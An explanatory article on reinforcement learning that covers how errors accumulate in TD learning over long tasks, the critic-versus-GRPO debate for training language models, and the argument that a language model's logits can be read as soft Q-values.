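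AlphaZero trains its value estimate v to match the actual result of the game, not another estimate, so it does not bootstrap. Its data are also nearly on-policy, because they come from its own recent games. Its success is good evidence that networks can learn very accurate values, but not much evidence about whether TD learning is reliable.

AlphaZero also relies on search, in addition to its value function. DeepMind measured the contribution of search in AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that played only Go. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the network alone, playing its most probable move. That gap corresponds to odds of roughly 200,000 to 1 in the full program's favor in a single game. Search on this scale is possible because the rules of a board game let a program predict exactly what position follows each move. The cleaning robot would need a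 learned model of its building to search this way.

### Whether value learning scales

AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, but a robot can't collect unlimited data, which is why off-policy learning from stored data matters. Park (2025), in *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, estimates that a robot would need more than several months to collect as many samples as developers use to train a language model with reinforcement learning. Q-learning can reuse old data many times, but how much this helps depends on whether it keeps improving with more data and computing power.

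The answer depends partly on what "scaling" means. Rybkin and colleagues studied how much data and computing power it takes to reach a chosen level of performance on standard simulated control tasks. They mainly varied the number of training updates per new piece of data. More updates reduce the amount of data needed, down to a minimum, but use more computing power. They fitted formulas for this trade-off to small runs, and the formulas correctly predicted how much larger runs would require. This contradicts the common belief that value-based methods are too erratic for such predictions. However, the study kept network size constant and used tasks that the methods could already do.

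Park asks about harder tasks, especially ones that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions in a row. He argues that every TD target contains an estimate, every estimate contains some error, and the errors add up over a long task. In next-token prediction, by contrast, the target is the token that actually came next. He also points out that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, including AlphaZero and the training of language models, do not rely on one-step TD learning from old data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because fresh data are easy to generate for games and text, so developers have little need for off-policy methods there. His criticism also doesn't cover all value functions. Many on-policy methods train a critic, but they can use longer stretches of actual rewards, so they accumulate less error.

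The experiments behind the post are stronger evidence. For *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They gave the agents the exact state instead of images and made sure the data covered the necessary skills. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not fix the problem.

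To isolate the cause, the researchers built a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared one-step DQN with a version whose targets add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. Both had similar errors on their training targets, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the goal. Using several recorded rewards per target also improved results on many of the robot tasks.

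TD learning is not the only cause of failure, though. One of the four standard methods imitates the data and learns no values, yet it failed too. On the cube task, the improvement came from splitting the policy in two, with one part choosing intermediate goals and the other pursuing them. Long tasks are hard for policies as well as for value functions, and even the best method in the study did not master all four tasks.

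Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an exact account of how errors add up. Take a chain of states with no randomness and no discounting, and call the gap between a state's estimate and its TD target the one-step error. True values have no such gap. Subtracting the true equation from the estimated one shows that

value error here = one-step error here + value error at the next state.

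Applying this repeatedly shows that the error at the start is the sum of all the one-step errors along the way. Over 1,000 steps, one-step errors of 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, and to about 0.3 if they are random and independent. The learned value can therefore be badly wrong even when the training loss is tiny.

In their combination-lock test, the error of one-step TD grew about a thousandfold when the chain became eight times longer. Accumulation of one-step errors alone would normally produce much less growth, a factor of about 2.8 if the errors were independent and 8 if they were all in the same direction. Accumulation therefore seems to explain only part of the increase, and the one-step errors themselves probably also got larger on the longer chains.

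The drawback of longer targets is that they include the effects of any bad actions in the records. If an agent in the data took a wrong turn after a good move, a 64-step target gives the good move too low a value. In the same test, 64-step learning failed once the data included a few wrong actions. Xu and colleagues therefore extend a target past a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, their method succeeded 74 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for the best ordinary TD method. Even so, 77 per cent of its targets were one-step targets, so most of the benefit came from choosing which ones to extend. The method depends on the critic's rankings, which may be wrong early in training.

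Several other groups have attacked the same problem:

- Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, keep one-step targets but add a penalty when the estimates conflict with the rewards recorded over several steps. In Xu and colleagues' comparison this method reached 62 per cent.
- Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, train the system to choose how far ahead each target should look, and report better results than fixed-length methods across 50 tasks.
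- *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts the state any chosen number of steps ahead, so that a system can learn values from simulated futures.
- Park proposed a "divide and conquer" approach in a later post, *RL without TD learning* (2025). It estimates the value of a long route from the values of two shorter ones. A 1,000-step route takes only about ten halvings, which leaves far fewer links for errors to pass through.

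Another obstacle is that making value networks larger has often made them worse. In this kind of research, they typically have about a million parameters. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers as Q-functions on tasks with two cubes. As the network grew from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters, average success fell from 46 per cent to 6 per cent. The larger networks ended up relying on only a few of their inputs, and their value estimates jumped erratically between similar states. Adding a term to the loss that kept attention spread more widely reversed the trend, and across 25 tasks the largest network did 43 per cent better than the smallest. This suggests that some of the trouble with large value networks comes from fixable details of training. But language models have far more than 26 million parameters, and the result does not show that the improvement would continue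 at that scale.

Methods that use a value function only as a critic for an on-policy agent look more predictable. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained such agents on two video games. Average score was a poor basis for forecasts, because rewards can jump when an agent discovers a new skill. They therefore gave each agent an Elo rating based on how often it outscored other agents on the same game levels, and this rating rose steadily with computing power. Forecasts for runs with 100 times the computing power of the runs used to fit the trend were about 80 points too high, a moderate error. One of these larger runs scored 54.0 per cent on Craftax, a difficult survival game, compared with a previous published best of 20.6 per cent, although the run used more than 30 times as much game data.

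Even there the trend had an exception. Over one range of computing budgets in Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one before falling behind again. The researchers attribute this to the agents giving up fighting as they learned a more rewarding skill, entering the dungeon. Swapping skills needs less capacity than accumulating them, and the smaller network could train on more gameplay with the same computing budget. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment, and they have not tested whether their results extend to Q-learning.

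## How a training loss differs from a value function

DQN has both a loss, which scores its parameters, and a value function, which scores states. The loss has no further use after training, and usually can't be computed for new situations because the right answers aren't available. A value function can remain useful, as in AlphaZero, which uses one in its search before every move.

A value function can have a low training loss on a state it rates as bad. Suppose AlphaZero is in a losing position, its network outputs −0.95, and it then loses, which counts as −1. The squared error is only 0.0025, even though the output is close to the lowest possible value. If training pushed outputs up instead of making them accurate, the network would output 1 for every position and be useless for choosing moves. Engineers train the value function to be accurate, and the policy then steers toward states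 with high values, so "maximising a value over states" is a poor description of the training.

Reward differs from both the training loss and the value function. In chess, the reward arrives at the end of the game, and the value function predicts it from the first move onward. Similarly, a reward model or an automatic checker scores a language model's finished answer, while a critic predicts that score from an unfinished one.

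An engineer can treat the negative of a policy's average return over all starting states as a loss, because that average depends on the policy's parameters. But changing those parameters changes what the agent does, and so changes the data, whereas the three battery trips stayed the same whatever line we drew through them.

### Training methods compared

| Method | What the network approximates | Where the targets come from | Who generates the data | Does the future count? |
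|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The function from inputs to labels | People or measurements | The outside world | No |
| Language-model pretraining | The probability of each possible next token | The token that actually came next | The people who wrote the text | Only as far as the next token |
| Value-based reinforcement learning | The expected return from a state or action | Rewards, usually combined with the network's own later estimates | The agent, or another policy | Yes |
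| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | No known function; training looks for a policy with a high return | There are no targets, only rewards for the actions tried | The agent | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on a language model with verifiable rewards | As above, with tokens as actions | A checker's score for the whole answer | The model itself | Yes, up to the end of the answer |

Deep learning is a way to represent and fit functions, while reinforcement learning is a class of problems and the methods for solving them, so the two are not rivals. An image classifier uses only deep learning, Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe program uses only reinforcement learning because it stores its values in a table, and AlphaZero uses both. The alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised learning, where somebody supplies the right answers.

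The phrase "function approximation" describes the policy-gradient rows least well. Even if we call the best possible policy the target, nobody has examples of its behaviour to fit.

### Learning a policy without values

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Suppose a model gives answer y to a question with probability π(y) and receives reward R(y). Its expected reward is

J = sum over all y of π(y)·R(y)

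Write ∇ for the slope with respect to the parameters. The parameters affect only π, so

∇J = sum over all y of ∇π(y)·R(y)

There are far too many possible answers to compute this sum. But the slope of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), so we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y)·∇log π(y):

∇J = sum over all y of π(y)·R(y)·∇log π(y) = average of R(y)·∇log π(y)

The average is over answers that the model produces, so a program can estimate it by sampling some. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992. It uses only the reward's value, not its slope, so a program that returns "right" or "wrong" can supply the reward. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log π(y) is a sum with one term per token. Each term is the negative of the pretraining loss for that token. The basic policy gradient therefore amounts to pretraining on the model's own answers, with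 each answer weighted by its reward.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), currently 0.25. The slope of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.75, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p = −0.25. Each answer contributes its reward times its slope to the estimate. A right answer has a reward of 1 and contributes 0.75, while a wrong answer has a reward of 0 and contributes nothing. The average contribution is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which equals the slope of p.

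But single samples are very noisy. Subtracting a fixed number, called a baseline, from every reward reduces the noise without changing the average, because the probabilities always add to 1, so the baseline's effects cancel. With a baseline of 0.25, a right answer contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one contributes −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047.

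The value of the current state is a natural baseline, and a critic learns to estimate it. The return minus this value estimates the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard reinforcement learning method for language models, trains such a critic. The critic's estimates are used to update the policy, but the policy can choose actions without them.

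### Comparing answers within a group

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1 without a critic, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Suppose it gives four answers and only the first is right:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus the mean (0.25) | Divided by the standard deviation (0.433) |
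|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers it for every token in the others. If the first answer contained a mistake that the model later corrected, the mistake gets the same credit as the correction. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits that step. The full method also limits how far one update can change a probability and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

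In GRPO, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the main part of the loss is zero at the start of an update, whether the model solves a quarter of its questions or three quarters. Developers therefore have to watch the average reward to see whether training is working.

Reinforcement learning can work on a large scale without a learned value function. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. (The score of 71.0 that Liu and colleagues list comes from an earlier version of the paper.) Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the reward depended only on the final answer and its format.

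The group's mean reward is still an estimate of the value of one state, the one in which the model has read the question and written nothing. GRPO has no estimates for the states after that, and this lack seems to matter more in other areas of reinforcement learning. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that group averages are generally not enough to replace a critic in those areas.

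### Why developers dropped the critic

The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two main reasons for training without a critic. A critic is usually about as large as the model it guides, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation. It also has to predict the final result from a partial answer, which may reveal little because a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier.

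DeepSeek also compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems. PPO's result depended heavily on a setting, λ, which controls how much the advantage estimates rely on the critic. With λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value at that point. With a lower λ, the critic's values at later tokens replace part of the final reward, whose weight shrinks by a factor of λ for every token still to come. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of 0.95, but came close at 1. This is probably because 0.95 to the power of 1,000 is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so with 1,000 tokens to go, the actual result has practically no influence on the early tokens, and the critic's errors take its place. Q-learning has the same problem on long tasks.

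*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of those errors directly. A model with 7 billion parameters completed each partial solution to competition problems 256 times, and the success rate served as the true value. At best, 65 per cent of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of that value. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at giving the highest value to the best of five sampled next steps. Its estimates also got worse toward the end of a solution, where prediction should be easier.

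The critic had seemed accurate by the usual test, since its predictions explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns. One plausible explanation is that a critic can score well by telling easy problems from hard ones. But the policy update depends on the difference in value between one step and the next. If a good step raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55, an error of 0.05 can hide the improvement completely.

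The same study also showed that accurate values help. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampling. They fed the partial solution back to the model, generated nine continuations, and averaged the rewards. Each training step took up to five times as long, but the method matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, then beat both PPO and GRPO. This works because a language model's state is only text, which a program can restore at will. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that the method takes a lot of computation for long answers, since the number of extra continuations grows with the length. Restoring an earlier state is also harder when an agent has changed files on a computer.

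### The return of critics

Researchers began using critics again in 2025 and 2026, partly because they had found specific faults in earlier training methods. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports that critics often predicted values below 0 or above 1 when the only possible rewards were 0 and 1. Qi, Zhou and Lee forced the predictions into that range, trained the critic on final results instead of its own later estimates, and made λ depend on the length of the answer. With these changes, training on one answer per question worked as well as or better than a group method with 16 answers per question, for the same total number of answers. They also found that explained variance, the usual test of a critic, can approach 100 per cent when the targets contain the critic's own estimates, even if the critic predicts real outcomes badly.

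Needing only one answer especially helps when training agents, because their attempts at a task vary greatly in length and a group method has to wait for the slowest one. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on each attempt as soon as it finished. They updated the critic twice as often as the policy, froze part of the critic's network, and pretrained the critic on much more data. Their model scored 97.3 per cent on AIME 2025 and 29.8 per cent on a test of repairing real software. GRPO with the same safeguards against unstable updates scored 93.5 and 27.0 per cent. Developers then used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

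Pretraining the critic seems to matter a lot. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that a reproduction without the pretrained critic, which is not public, beat GRPO on agent tasks but lost to it on reasoning tasks with a single answer. Conventional critics can add very little. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of GRPO averaged 50.0 per cent on mathematics tests, and three runs with a conventional critic averaged 50.9. A critic that reasons in text before giving its estimate did clearly better than either.

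Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, get values for every token without training a critic. They start from a formula for the best policy when there is a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. For that policy, every token satisfies

β·log(π/π_ref) − β·KL = reward + V(text after the token) − V(text before it)

π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the token, β is the strength of the penalty, and KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tokens the policy might choose. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, so a program can compute the advantage from the two models' probabilities. When we add the equation over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus the value of the question. VIMPO estimates that value with the group's mean reward and trains the policy to make the two sides match. In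 the group of four above, the left-hand sides should add up to 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.

VIMPO averaged 39.5 per cent on four mathematics tests, against 37.4 for GRPO. With a quarter of the rewards flipped at random, it scored 35.9 against 32.2. The evidence is thin, since it comes from single runs of one 4-billion-parameter model, with no comparison to a well-tuned critic. The theory also has a gap, because the formula holds exactly only for the best policy and the training target fixes only the total for each answer. Many ways of dividing that total among thousands of tokens would satisfy the target, and nothing guarantees that a policy in the middle of training has found the right one.

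The broadest comparison so far suggests that the choice depends mainly on how many attempts go into each update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. A critic reduces noise, but its errors push the update in a slightly wrong direction. Averaging over more attempts removes noise and leaves the wrong direction as it was. They approximate the match between an estimated update and the ideal one, where 1 is perfect, as

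match = c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of attempts, ν is the noise, and c is the best match that any number of attempts could achieve. For illustration, give a critic c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a group method c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts the critic is ahead, 0.57 to 0.30. With 10,000 it is behind, 0.80 to 0.95. The two are equal at 1,500.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. For agents working at a command line, critics beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. A critic with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 hours of processor time instead of 342, although each method had only one training run. Critics did better relative to GRPO on longer tasks. On a simulated pendulum, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake a critic that relied heavily on its own later estimates when the task lasted 5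 steps, but 65,536 when it lasted 200.

### Sutskever's argument for value functions

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had predicted that critics, or learned value functions, would return. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published on 25 November 2025, he said that with the usual method a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps and learn nothing until somebody grades its solution. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach and finds it unpromising could learn right then not to try it again. When Patel raised DeepSeek's objection that values are too hard to predict from partial answers, Sutskever replied that it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning".

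Later results support Sutskever on that point. The critic in VinePPO was poor, but better training recipes fixed much of the problem within two years. However, the critics in Wei and colleagues' experiments had access to the reference solution or the tests used to grade the work, which a person would not have. Qi and colleagues got good results without such access, so it does not seem essential.

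Sutskever also said that anything a value function can do can be done without one, only more slowly. This fits the command-line experiments, where GRPO caught up with the critics once it had enough attempts. But GRPO was slower only on small budgets. At 2,048 attempts per update, it matched the critics with 18 to 29 per cent less computation.

His central claim, that a model could learn before a task ends, is still largely untested. The critic models used by Hou and colleagues, like those used by Wei and by Qi, learn from final results, and the policy updates only after a complete attempt. The critic improves how credit is divided afterwards. To learn from an abandoned attempt, the model would have to use the critic's estimate in place of a result. The closest example in these experiments is a critic that relies heavily on its own later estimates, which helped when there were few attempts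 but did worst when there were many.

Sutskever compared value functions with emotions. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into the human value function, and that they serve us well in a changed world because they are simple. He also said that a value function lets a teenager who is learning to drive judge, without a teacher, how badly it is going.

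The comparison is suggestive, but one case told from memory can't establish it, and the injury may have damaged more than emotion. Emotions also seem to cover more than one of the terms in this comparison. Pain from a hot stove is more like a reward because it arrives with the event, while dread before an exam is more like a value because it predicts something. Most importantly, the driver uses this sense while driving and carries it into new situations, whereas developers train a language model's critic for one policy and discard it when training ends. One step toward a more general critic is V₀, which *SPO++* (2026) describes as a fixed, general-purpose model that predicts a policy's chance of success. But V₀ predicts from the question alone, so it could not detect a mistake the policy makes while answering.

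## Whether a language model is a value function

A critic is usually a separate network that learns to predict how a piece of writing will turn out. Some researchers argue that a language model is already a value function, because its scores for possible next tokens have the mathematical form of Q-values. This is true for a special kind of value and for some reward, but that reward may not be success at a task, so an ordinary language model doesn't necessarily predict how well its text will do at one.

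### Writing as a decision problem

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats text generation as a reinforcement learning decision problem in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker. Rewards can arrive at any token and are not discounted.

This is an unusually simple problem. The model always knows what state an action leads to, and it can never return to an earlier state, because the text only gets longer. The possible texts therefore form a tree that branches at every token. (In a conversation, other people also add text, so the next state is uncertain. The results below are for text that the model writes alone.)

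A language model has the same form as a Q-function for this problem, since it takes in a state and outputs one number, a logit, for each action. DQN did the same with game screens and joystick moves. But DQN normally played the action with the highest number, while a language model usually turns its logits into probabilities and samples a token from them. To treat logits as values, we need a kind of value for which sampling this way is optimal.

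### Soft values

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning provides one. It adds a bonus to the reward for being unpredictable, equal to −log π(a) whenever the policy takes an action a that had probability π(a). The best policy then spreads its choices:

π(a) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log of the sum over all actions a of exp(Q(s, a))

This V is the soft value of the state. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 0. The soft value is log(e² + 1), or about 2.13, and the policy takes the better action with probability 0.88. Its average Q-value is 1.76 and its entropy bonus is 0.37, for a total of 2.13, compared with 2 for always taking the better action.

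A number β sets the size of the bonus. As β gets smaller, the soft value approaches the highest Q-value and the policy almost always takes the best action. The examples below use β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

For text, the soft Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = reward for a + V(text after a)

It differs from the optimal Bellman equation only in how V combines the Q-values, taking the logarithm of a sum instead of the maximum.

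### From whole texts to next tokens

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives this equation from the chain rule of probability. The paper starts with an energy-based model, which gives each complete text a single score and makes the text's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Suppose a language has two tokens, a and b, and every text is two tokens long.

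| Text | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 7.39 | 0.534 |
| ab | 0 | 1.00 | 0.072 |
| ba | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 |
| bb | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 |

By the chain rule, the probability of aa is the probability of starting with a times the probability of a second a after the first. The probability of starting with a is the sum of the rows for aa and ab, which is 0.61.

A next-token model can produce exactly these probabilities. Its first logit for a combines the scores of both texts that start with a, so it is log(e² + 1) = 2.13. Its first logit for b is log(e + e) = 1.69. These logits give probabilities of 0.61 for a and 0.39 for b. After an a, the logits are the scores 2 and 0, so a second a has probability 0.88.

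The first logits are the soft values of the two states that the model can reach, so the first choice reflects what can follow. The first token is more likely to be a because another a can follow it. Neither first token has an immediate reward, so a model that used only immediate reward would choose between them evenly. A model that used the plain average of the final scores would also choose evenly, because that average is 1 in both cases.

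Blondel and colleagues prove that this mapping is one to one, so every assignment of rewards to tokens corresponds to exactly one set of logits, and vice versa. Converting logits to rewards takes little computation, because it only requires subtracting the soft value of the next state. The reverse requires summing over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations of 100 tokens.

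Pretraining avoids this sum by learning the logits directly from examples. Blondel and colleagues prove that a next-token model and a model that scores whole texts have the same minimum loss, and that both give the same probabilities when they reach it.

This result is a reply to the argument that a language model can't plan ahead because it only learns to predict the next token. Suppose all the good proofs of a theorem begin with an odd-looking substitution. A perfect predictor of good proofs would give that substitution a high probability on the first line, long before its purpose became clear. Other researchers had argued that next-token training is inherently short-sighted, but Blondel and colleagues reply that the problem is the difficulty of minimizing the loss, not the loss itself.

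The reply defends the training objective, but it doesn't show that any particular model plans. The correct logit has to equal the result of a sum over futures, but a network could produce it without evaluating any futures, for example by using memorized openings of similar proofs.

### From any language model to a reward

Rafailov and colleagues apply the mapping in the other direction. They treat any language model's logits as Q-values, compute the soft value of each state, and define the reward for a token as its logit minus the soft value of the text after it. The model's probabilities are then exactly optimal for this reward, so every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

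Their purpose was to explain Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model. DPO instead uses an implicit reward:

implicit reward of an answer = β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. The loss falls as the preferred answer's implicit reward rises above the rejected answer's. The implicit reward is a sum of one term per token.

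Rafailov and colleagues checked whether these parts make sense. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. One post described a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary of it to say $250,000 and a management position, and the token rewards showed where both errors were, although the training data contained only judgments of whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

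The researchers also tested beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step. If the probabilities encode values, searching for a text with a high total probability should work like searching for one with a high reward. When the search kept five partial texts, the model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10 to 15 per cent more often, with GPT-4 as the judge. When it kept more, the summaries became very long and their quality fell, which the researchers interpret as a sign of optimising an imperfect reward too strongly. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, since beam search improved translation systems long before anyone described them as Q-functions.

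### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The main objection to reading much into this result is that it applies to every language model, including one with random parameters, because any policy is optimal for some reward. For example, suppose a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time receives a reward of log 0.6 = −0.51 for heads and log 0.4 = −0.92 for tails, plus the bonus for unpredictability. The best possible policy is then to land heads exactly 60 per cent of the time. The coin already does this, but that is no reason to think it values heads.

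The same recipe works for any policy. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives it, the policy is optimal, because the reward only measures resemblance to that policy. The mapping therefore redescribes the model's behaviour and makes no new prediction about it. Rafailov and colleagues themselves note that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. To make the claim informative, we have to choose a reward independently and then check whether the model's numbers predict it. (Even that would not show that the model pursues the reward, which is a separate question.)

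The values are also not unique. Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the two-token language, we could raise the logits after an a from 2 and 0 to 7 and 5, and the model would behave as before. But the soft value of that state would rise from 2.13 to 7.13. The reward for the first a would become 2.13 − 7.13 = −5, and the reward for the second token would be 7 or 5. The total rewards for aa and ab would still be 2 and 0.

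We can even shift the logits so that every state has a soft value of zero, which happens whenever the logits equal the log probabilities. Such values are useless for comparing states. The model's behaviour determines only the differences between the total scores of complete texts that answer the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards related by such shifts lead to the same optimal policy and predict the same preferences between answers. This is enough for DPO, which only compares answers, but not for estimating a half-finished solution's chance of success.

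### Frequency and value

Pretraining does suggest a reward. For a perfectly pretrained model, it can be the logarithm of a whole text's probability in the training data. The beginning of a text then has a high soft value if a large share of the data starts that way. This reward measures how common a text is rather than how good it is. In a collection of beginners' chess games, for example, the most common move in some position may lose the queen. A good predictor of those games gives that move a high logit, even though the move has a low Q-value for winning.

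This explains an apparent contradiction. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) write in *Q-SFT* that a Q-function cannot be naturally derived from a pretrained language model, because the model outputs probabilities. They mean the Q-function for a chosen task, such as winning a word game, while Rafailov and colleagues mean the Q-function for whatever reward fits the model.

Reinforcement learning can bring the two meanings closer together. Suppose there is a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

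π_ref(answer) · exp(reward / β)

If the reference model is right with probability 0.25, β is 0.5, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, right answers get a weight of 0.25 × e² = 1.85 and wrong ones keep a weight of 0.75. The probability of a right answer rises to 0.71. We can also recover the reward difference from the two models. The ratio of new to old probability is 2.85 for right answers and 0.385 for wrong ones, and multiplying the difference between the logarithms of these ratios by β gives the reward difference of 1. The change in the model's probabilities therefore contains the task's reward in this ideal case, which real training only approaches.

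### What happens with a real network

The one-to-one mapping applies to unrestricted functions, which could be gigantic tables with a separate entry for every text. A trained network can only approximate them. Blondel and colleagues therefore bound the resulting error:

KL ≤ 2 × T × (largest error in any logit)

T is the maximum length of the text, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is again an average log ratio of two models' probabilities, here for whole texts instead of single tokens. If the largest error is 0.01, the divergence for texts of two tokens is at most 0.04, so the models are nearly identical. For texts of 1,000 tokens, the divergence could be as high as 20, and the probabilities could typically differ by a factor of about 500 million. The actual divergence may be much smaller, because the bound assumes the largest error at every token, but the bound guarantees little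 for long texts unless the logits are extremely accurate.

Blondel and colleagues also show that some transformer can make the logit error as small as we like, provided that its internal representations grow with the size of the vocabulary. Like the universal approximation theorems, this result doesn't establish whether training would find that transformer. Next-token prediction may well be harder than scoring whole texts, because a next-token model must account for the effect of all possible continuations using only the text so far, while a whole-text model scores finished text. They leave a formal comparison to future work.

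Their experiments used languages small enough to check every text. One had a vocabulary of eight tokens and texts of length four, giving 4,096 possible texts, and the other had four tokens and texts of length eight, giving 65,536. They trained transformers with about 3,600 or 77,000 parameters, some as next-token models and some as whole-text models. Both kinds reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. After the researchers applied the mapping, the two sets of logits also agreed closely.

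The exception was when nearly all the probability belonged to one text. The models' probabilities still converged, but their logits did not, even after the researchers removed constant shifts, which don't affect the probabilities. A token with a logit 20 below the best one almost never appears, and neither does a token 50 below it, so training does very little to correct errors in that difference. Two models can therefore behave almost identically even though their logits, read as values, differ for the bad options.

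### Implicit rewards as judges

DPO's implicit reward can be tested in practice against people's preferences, which don't come from the model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an explicit reward model, which adds a new output to the language model and computes a score from its internal activations at the end of the answer. The researchers trained both kinds from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. They then measured how often each kind preferred the better of two answers, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

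| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

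The implicit reward lost the most accuracy when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. In a smaller experiment, both kinds of model were trained to score answers that agreed with a statement above answers that disagreed, and both did so perfectly on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward scored the right answer higher only about 2 per cent of the time.

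The explanation is that the probabilities of all possible first words must sum to one. If training raises the probability that an answer begins with "Yes", other first words must lose probability, and these may include "Certainly", which means the same thing. The explicit reward has no such competition between words, and two answers with similar internal representations get similar scores. Razin and colleagues prove that in the extreme case where answers are one word long and training leaves the internal representations fixed, no amount of training improves the implicit reward's ability to tell which of two unseen words is better.

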